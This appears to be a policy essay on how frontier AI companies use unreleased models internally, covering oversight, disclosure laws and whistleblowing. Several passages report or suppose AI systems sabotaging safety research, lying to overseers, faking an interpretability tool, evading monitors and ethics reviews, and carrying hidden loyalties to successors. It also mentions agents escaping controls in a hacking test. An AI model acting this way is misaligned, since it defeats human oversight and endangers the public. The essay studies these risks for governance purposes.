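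A silo can also fill up with people who agree. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the government requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models, and some people sympathetic to AI safety lose their roles or their jobs because they might blow the whistle. The prevailing attitude is that the company's techniques seem to work and that doubters must prove otherwise. NASA's managers shifted the burden of proof onto doubters in much the same way during Columbia's last flight.

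Outsiders with no stake in the project could challenge this sort of reasoning, but each of them might leak the secret. For that reason, Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in only a few outside experts, although the president could not evaluate the company's safety case without help.

Reviewers may also run out of time. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. They imagine an internal system that raises the gain to nine times a year. A year of ordinary progress would then take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but on an exponential scale the rate doubles. Tripling it would require a 27-fold gain each year, and a year of ordinary progress would then take four months.

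Suppose a thorough review takes two months. In that time, algorithms improve by about 20% at the old pace and by 44% at the ninefold pace. The company may have a better system waiting before the reviewers finish with the current one, and Stix and colleagues think it would want to switch as soon as it could.

They also describe how a system could escape oversight by being useful. A company asks it to improve AI research, and it cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and freedom. It then runs into obstacles such as lengthy ethics reviews, and gets better results when it quietly works around them. Training rewards those results, which also reinforces the evasions. Eventually the system avoids oversight routinely, and it has enough access to alter its own training or sabotage research that would expose it. No company has reported a case that went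 this far. The early steps are more familiar, since training does strengthen shortcuts that earn rewards, and Mythos Preview occasionally tried to get round restrictions.

Speed is also an argument for keeping the group small, because an agent might copy itself to other computers while a large committee was still talking. This is a good reason to let one person on duty shut a model down immediately, but a much weaker reason to let the same person decide alone to switch it back on, when a few days' delay would usually cost only money. Small groups also don't always act quickly. Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.

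### More reviewers, or different ones?

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for flaws in a company's safety work. The benefit depends heavily on whether the additional people would make the same mistakes as the first ones.

Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of spotting it. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is 0.98^*n*. Thirty reviewers would find the flaw about 45% of the time, and 3,000 would almost always find it.

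Reviewers who learned the same methods and trust the same tests are not independent. If half the time the flaw lies in a blind spot they all share, 30 reviewers find it about 23% of the time and 3,000 find it 50% of the time, the maximum for any number of reviewers. The last row of the table divides the reviewers into three equal groups. The flaw has a 50% chance of lying in each group's blind spot, independently of the other groups.

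| Reviewers | 30 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 45% | Almost 100% |
| One blind spot shared by all | 23% | 50% |
| Three groups with separate blind spots | 25% | 88% |

Variety hardly helps a panel of 30. A varied panel that size would still miss the flaw three times out of four, because ten reviewers would probably miss it even if it were outside their blind spot. With 3,000 people, variety raises the success rate from 50% to 88%, so a company that hires hundreds of testers and trains them all in its own methods may gain much less than it expects. These figures are invented, and real blind spots overlap only partly, but Castle Bravo shows that a whole team of experts can overlook the same thing.

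Most outsiders would know far less than the company's specialists. Suppose each outsider has only a 0.02% chance of spotting the flaw, a hundredth of the original figure. Three thousand of them would still find it 45% of the time, provided their errors were independent and they could see enough of the evidence. Ten outstanding specialists with a 20% chance each would find it 89% of the time if their errors were also independent. But if the ten shared a blind spot half the time, as close colleagues easily might, their success rate would also fall to 45%.

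Outsiders make mistakes too. If each of 3,000 reviewers has a 1% chance of reporting a flaw that does not exist, the company will have about 30 false alarms to investigate. A company in a hurry might stop reading the reports. Kokotajlo also accepts that the same tiny group, with the same biases, would make the important decisions, but he hopes that a more representative range of people would at least take part in the discussion beforehand.

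### A vote in *AI 2027*

Finding a flaw helps only if somebody acts on it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. This evidence isn't proof, but OpenBrain's human safety researchers circulate a memo arguing that it is cause for concern.

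After a whistleblower leaks the memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

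The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4's successor later gives the committee reassuring evidence, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the successor's thoughts are harmless.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise and reduces groupthink. They question isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict each other, and this gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut the model down. If each researcher had an independent 2% chance of finding the flaw, going from 10 people to 50 would raise the chance that at least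 one of them found it from 18% to 64%.

If two members changed sides, the vote in one ending would become the vote in the other. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose both outcomes, so the vote isn't evidence of how a real committee would behave. The scenario also gives only mixed support for openness. The leak happens in both endings, and although public pressure contributes to the decision to slow down in one, it fails to prevent the decision to continue in the other.

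### What an obedient system could do for its owners

Even if a company's safety work succeeds, someone still has to give the system its orders. Traditional coups need soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use AI to seize power without such helpers. They worry about leaders who replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, secret loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

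Stix and colleagues give an example in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have exclusive, unrestricted use of their company's next system. They may plan from the start to use it for their own ends, or drift into doing so after harmless early requests. The system can write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and organise complicated schemes. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but wrongdoing with this system might do neither. Officials unaware of the system's abilities would not know what to look for.

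In a milder case that Kokotajlo describes, the leaders of a project fear that they will be tried for earlier reckless decisions if they give up power, so they ask their AIs how to avoid a trial.

*AI 2027* describes how a secret loyalty could spread. A few executives and security staff add hidden instructions to a system, which still appears to serve the company and its customers. When it helps build the next system, it passes the loyalty on. After several generations, disloyal systems might be running in government offices and military equipment. Alternatively, if a system's rules tell it to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make its successor secretly loyal to him, which would probably not even be illegal. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider such a power grab "far from inevitable". Developers could, for example, train systems to refuse to help secretly change their successors'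 goals, and let many people see the logs of what anyone asks the systems to do.

An insider could bias a model through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's request. Stix and colleagues cite a minor incident at xAI. According to reports, apparently confirmed by an xAI engineer, Grok 3's system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice because the public could use Grok 3, but they would have no such chance with a model used only inside the company.

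Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning a coup. Stix and colleagues expect that a company with a mostly AI workforce might outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any industry it entered, faster than regulators could respond. A government that came to depend on the company's systems for defence or intelligence would find it hard to discipline the company. Employees would also lose influence. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, but that threat would have little effect at a company whose AI systems could do its employees' jobs.

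The risk of a coup is the part of Kokotajlo's argument with the least evidence. Nobody is known to have attempted one this way, and the scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything companies have shown the public. In 2026 the US government still had enough influence to approve OpenAI's first customers for a new model, although OpenAI had agreed to this.

The dangers from ambitious people and misaligned AI can also combine. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that people attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, they would have made it much easier for the AI to take power for itself.

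Competitors can limit what any one group can do if they stay close behind. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its new scenario, two strong competitors are only a month behind the leader, OpenBrain.

A one-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.2 times as long as its rivals' models can, which is too small an advantage to take over a country. But in the original story, Agent-4 achieves a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a month's lead would be worth about four years of ordinary progress. Close competition offers some protection against concentrated power, but it also gives every company a reason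 to skip the checks that might reveal a misaligned system, which makes misplaced trust more likely.

### When one company acts for everybody

A company whose leaders are careful and public-spirited can still harm the rest of the world by acting alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe one reason in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when several parties could each take a step that affects everyone, and each will go ahead if it estimates that the overall benefit is positive. Because estimates vary, the most optimistic party in effect decides for all of them.

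Suppose five companies could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody could then take back. The true value of doing so is −1 on some scale, and each company estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single company has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating a positive value. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. If they acted on the average of their estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the chance of a mistake to about 1%.

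Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that a party in this position talk to the others or defer to the group's view. If it can't do either, it should at least consider that the others may have held back for good reason. A company can't follow this advice if its rivals keep their models and their reasoning secret. Anthropic explained why it was withholding Mythos Preview from general sale, which gave other developers of similar models a reason to recheck their own estimates.

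The curse applies only if several parties can act. If one company has a model that nobody else can match, there is only one estimate, and the chance of a mistake in the example is 16%. That may still be far too high, but it doesn't depend on the number of competitors. The curse applies to internal use of a model only if the risks extend beyond the company, as they did for Hugging Face. The benefit of pooling estimates also shrinks if all the companies make the same error.

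By the same arithmetic, giving too many people a veto makes it more likely that a good release is blocked. If the true value of a release is +1 and any one of five overseers can block it, the most pessimistic overseer decides, and they wrongly stop the release 58% of the time. Outside reviewers who can criticise a decision but cannot individually block it avoid this problem.

The curse can apply to disclosure too. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to withhold results suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its findings, and Szilard and Fermi then published theirs. A single AI company or employee could similarly reveal a dangerous method that everyone else had decided to keep secret. Kokotajlo's compromise would reduce this risk, because test results and safety arguments are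 much less useful to an attacker than a model's weights.

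## What must a company tell governments, and what may its staff say?

No US federal statute requires an AI company to tell the government what an unreleased model can do. President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that made developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The current duties come from three states and the European Union.

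California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because their rules are so similar and developers operate across the country.

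### What the states ask about internal use

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to do this. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

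A developer must publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, which in these laws means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish this report. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in this sense when it gave partners access. If so, and if the model was above the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish something about the model's risks in April 2026. The law requires only summaries, and the company's system card went much further.

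A large developer has three main duties concerning internal use of its models. Its published safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, and how it reviews the risk before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents, including those that happen during internal use.

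The public never sees the quarterly summaries. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models. Late amendments made these assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The table compares the state laws with the EU's rules. The New York column is based on the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except that the penalties come from the version the state senate passed.

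| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| What triggers a regular report | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same | Placing a model on the market; partly open to interpretation for internal use |
| Timing of regular reports | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | As in New York | Before a model goes on the market, with later updates |
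| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; also the attorney general for incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
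| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The same | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as "large", earns $1 million in about 18 hours. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

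The states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise binding, but the company can still change the framework. It only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Illinois adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers whether the company follows the law and its own framework. An auditor could find that a company skipped a promised assessment of a model used internally, but would not have to test the model.

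### Which incidents count?

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other category, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test meant to provoke it.

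Under these definitions, a foreign government could steal a model and use it quietly for months without the developer having to report the theft to any of the three states. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably did not qualify either. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, 15 days after its security team documented the breach and two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. SB 53 still would not have required the email to Australia, because reports go to state officials and not to the victim.

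The Hugging Face attack is a closer case, because OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls during a hacking test. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception of the developer, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the agents' behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Does the EU cover models that stay inside the company?

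The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Code of Practice sets out how signatories can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

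But the Act's duties for such models mostly begin when a company places one on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a way the Act could still cover internal use. The Act counts supplying an AI system for one's "own use" in the EU as putting it into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, adds that when a company builds its own model into a system it puts into service, the model should count as being on the market. A company that connects a model to its code and computers has usually built such a system.

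The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The recital as a whole therefore supports Kwon and Casper's reading, although recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and no court is known to have ruled on this one.

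Even on that reading, it is unclear how much European officials would learn. Kwon and Casper expect them to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a general description of its procedures, and reports of serious incidents. The detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market, but if an internal model already counts as on the market under Recital 97, that report is arguably due too.

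The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. A company could describe the same work as research, so the exemption matters most for models that help build their successors.

### A model used for four months and never released

Suppose a large developer with offices in California, New York and Illinois starts using a new model extensively on 1 February 2027. Only its own staff in the United States use it. On 10 March, the staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company fixes the problem and retires the model on 31 May. It sends its regular summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

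| Date in 2027 | What the company must do | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Have a registration statement on file that identifies the company, not the model | New York and Illinois |
| 1 February | Follow its own published framework when it decides on extensive use | Nobody |
| 13 March | Report the incident | New York and Illinois |
| 25 March | Report the incident | California |
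| 31 March | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | All three states |
| 31 May | Nothing | Nobody |
| 30 June | Send the next summary, if it has made or updated an assessment | All three states |

Without the incident, the states would first hear of the risk from internal use two months after that use began. They might not learn that this model existed, because a company can summarise the risk from all its models together. The Illinois entries for summaries are slightly uncertain. The act gives no separate starting date for these summaries, but the framework they would normally rely on is not due until 2028.

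If a company uses a model for four months and must send a summary every three months, at least one summary will fall due while the model is in use. California lets the company set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. With a six-month schedule, if the model's start date fell at random within the cycle, there would be a one-in-three chance that no summary fell due until after the company had retired the model.

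The public would learn nothing about the model from these documents. California and New York would include the incident in annual reports in 2028, and Illinois in 2029, but only anonymised and combined with other incidents. If the deception had been less serious, or staff had not noticed it, the reports would not include it at all.

If some employees had used the model in the EU, the company might also have had to notify the European Commission. The notice would have been due within two weeks after the model crossed the EU's computing threshold, possibly before internal use began.

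### Why these rules can miss internal use

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to rules designed for ordinary products, which a company develops, then tests, then sells. A model used for research inside the company may do useful work while it is still being developed. It can go from occasional experiments to daily use without any single moment that counts as deployment.

Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. Whether use is extensive could depend on the number of users, the model's permissions, how long it runs or how heavily staff rely on it. If 30 researchers run thousands of copies of a model, the company could say the use is not extensive because there are only 30 users, while a regulator might look at the number of copies.

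Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools in February. By March, its abilities may be very different, even though no single change was large enough for the company to call it material. Suppose a company reassesses a model only when a single update improves its performance by at least 10%, and each weekly update improves it by 3%. After a 13-week quarter, the model is about 47% better (1.03^13 ≈ 1.47), but no update has triggered a new assessment. A company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed, but the laws leave such choices to the developer.

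Regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Customers, rivals and journalists produce information about released models, but almost none about internal ones. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would need to know which developer to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model that fails to comply would not affect one that was never released.

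New York's registration rule, which Illinois copied, partly solves this because it lets the state know which companies to watch. California's SB 53 has no such register. None of the three states receives the test results behind the quarterly summaries or has a routine way to check the summaries against what the company does. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, but honest errors made on reasonable grounds are not, and structural secrecy can lead to many such errors.

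The summaries still have some use despite these gaps, because a company has to put something in writing about internal risk four times a year, and that document can later show what its executives knew. Kwon and Casper also acknowledge that a stricter line between research and deployment could burden legitimate research. Most developers try many model versions that nobody would want to report.

### Could Washington override the states?

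By the beginning of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, arguing that a president has no power to eliminate state laws.

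Federal pressure can still affect state AI laws without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced a broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill originally would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a change that would let more protective state laws survive, but she did not publish its full text.

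Deciding which law is more protective may be hard and would require comparing them rule by rule. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California but has no whistleblower section, while Illinois requires audits that neither of the others does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports criticism of a provision in the bill that would block state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

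The Trump administration's other approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police" through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle examine work on unreleased models. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that kept that work from its auditor would risk embarrassment but could not be fined under the accord.

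### What investors must hear

Anthropic gained further duties when its shares began trading in November 2026. A listed company must publish regular financial reports, describe the main risks to its business and announce certain events within four business days. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

No rule makes a company announce a new AI capability just because it is material. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not violate the main ban on misleading investors, although a half-truth can. Anthropic could say nothing about an unreleased model's hacking ability, but it would risk liability if it told investors that none of its models posed a hacking risk while knowing otherwise. Employees who know of a material secret may not trade on it.

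Securities law could make Anthropic disclose a theft of model weights even when SB 53 does not require a report. Under rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the theft of Anthropic's best model would very likely be material to its investors. The US attorney general can delay such an announcement to protect national security or public safety.

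These rules protect investors, not the public. An ability that could endanger people without affecting Anthropic's profits might not be material at all.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees may know about a danger that no report mentions, and two kinds of contract can keep them quiet. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if they reveal nothing secret.

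In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disclose confidential information or criticize the company. The agreement had no end date, and those who signed could not acknowledge that it existed. People who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, risking equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

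Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, that other OpenAI agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal regulators.

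Anthropic acknowledged in the same month that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It later put a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Such policies are useful mainly before a dispute begins, because the company that wrote them also interprets them.

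### What the law protects

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using a contract or policy to silence certain employees, or punishing them for speaking up. It protects reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe the report is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

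An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the records about why it dismissed someone.

SB 53's protection has two large limits. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A tester of hacking abilities probably qualifies, but an engineer who happens to notice something alarming in a training run may not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments to the bill also removed contractors. Second, it protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a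 newspaper or posts on social media.

A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors accused in a report do not receive it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. If these rules covered those employees and they had used this channel instead, the directors should have heard within three months.

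The version of SB 315 that passed the Illinois senate has very similar protections, which apply from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower protections. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, including Brian Schatz. It would protect current employees, former employees and contractors who report a danger to public safety, public health or national security to regulators or Congress, even if the company has broken no law. No employment contract could waive that protection. There is no sign that the bill has left committee. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed whistleblower protections among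 the concessions the industry might make in return for a single national law.

### Proving a claim without giving away the secret

Suppose an employee believes that a new model can evade its monitors and that executives are ignoring the problem. If she says only that the model is dangerous, nobody outside the company can check her claim, but if she publishes the test behind it, she may reveal a trade secret or teach others how to defeat the monitoring.

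The details an employee discloses can also identify her. Perhaps 2,000 people use the model, but only eight have seen the appendix to its evaluation report. A general warning could have come from any of the 2,000, while a quotation from the appendix could have come from only those eight. The most convincing evidence is therefore often the most dangerous to share, and access logs make its source easier to find.

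The employee could avoid some of this by giving the test results to the attorney general in confidence. Under a 2016 federal law, people cannot be held liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests.

An employee who reports to officials may find it easier to prove that the company misled the state than that the model is dangerous. If the company wrote in its quarterly summary that its monitors work well, but internal test results show that they failed, officials can compare the two documents without settling any scientific dispute about AI. But she would probably need to know what was in the summary, which the company may have shown to very few people. Officials also need enough expertise to understand what she gives them.

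This approach does not help much when the company has broken no law. If executives honestly report a serious risk and decide to accept it, an employee who disagrees has no false statement to expose.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on the social network X. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous three years. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI that would soon be able to "hack anything". He also urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions for their work. Neither company replied immediately to requests for comment.

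Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in public. Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, as saying there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

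Their statements are good evidence of what some well-placed people at Anthropic believe. They contained no test results or names of unreleased models, so outsiders could not tell how much of the fear came from what the researchers had seen and how much from general arguments about AI. Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought ignoring them would be reckless. Critics suspected that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. That motive fits Coxon less well, since he had just left.

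A non-disparagement agreement would have forbidden most of what Coxon wrote, but a non-disclosure agreement probably would not have, because he revealed opinions and attitudes rather than technical secrets. Hubinger's and Marks's posts suggest that Anthropic's staff can express alarm in public, at least in general terms, but they do not show what would happen to an employee who published an evaluation.

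### Will Congress hear from employees?

A congressional committee could let the public hear directly from worried employees, as Representative Greg Casar demanded in November, according to IBTimes UK. It can subpoena witnesses, and a private confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse them from answering. In a closed session, witnesses could also present test results that would be dangerous to publish.

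Democrats will have the majorities to issue such subpoenas from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that the party will issue many subpoenas. It is less clear who would hold the hearings. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority.

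## How could outsiders scrutinise a model before its release?

A congressional committee would mostly hear about decisions that companies had already made. To question those decisions earlier, outsiders need information about a model while it is still inside the company. Kokotajlo, Apollo Research, and Charnock and colleagues have each proposed ways to give them that information.

### What the proposals would reveal

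Kokotajlo's proposals in his AI Futures essay go furthest. He wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would have to publish its best internal results on every important capability. It would also have to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally. It would publish a safety case, keep it up to date, invite comments, and let employees criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission.

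Researchers with this kind of access could query a model but not copy its weights. They could still misuse it or collect its answers to train a rival model. If one in a thousand worked for a hostile government or a criminal group, the company would have to catch about ten people through monitoring. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks the benefits outweigh this. He is less confident in these particular policies than in his account of the danger.

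Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose informing far fewer people. They want a company to write a system card before using a model internally, and to share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A new board and a technical team inside the company would supervise internal use. They suggest governments could offer energy and better security in return for the information.

Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes the idea of companies telling bodies such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI about "precursory capabilities", which are smaller abilities that together make up a dangerous one. For example, a company might report that a model can find software flaws but cannot yet turn them into working attacks.

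Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about a company's internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The company would publish general answers and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a card tied to a release can leave out unrelated internal work.

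| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: published scores | The best internal results | Everyone | Rivals and attackers hear of new abilities sooner |
| Kokotajlo: research access | How the models behave | Ten thousand researchers | Some researchers may misuse the models |
| Kokotajlo: safety case | Why the company thinks it is not endangering the public | Everyone | Embarrassment if the argument is weak |
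| Apollo Research | Capabilities, test results and safeguards before internal use | Cleared staff and government agencies | The public has to rely on officials |
| Charnock and colleagues | Answers to 15 questions | Everyone in outline; regulators and evaluators in detail | Regular paperwork, and answers that are hard to check |

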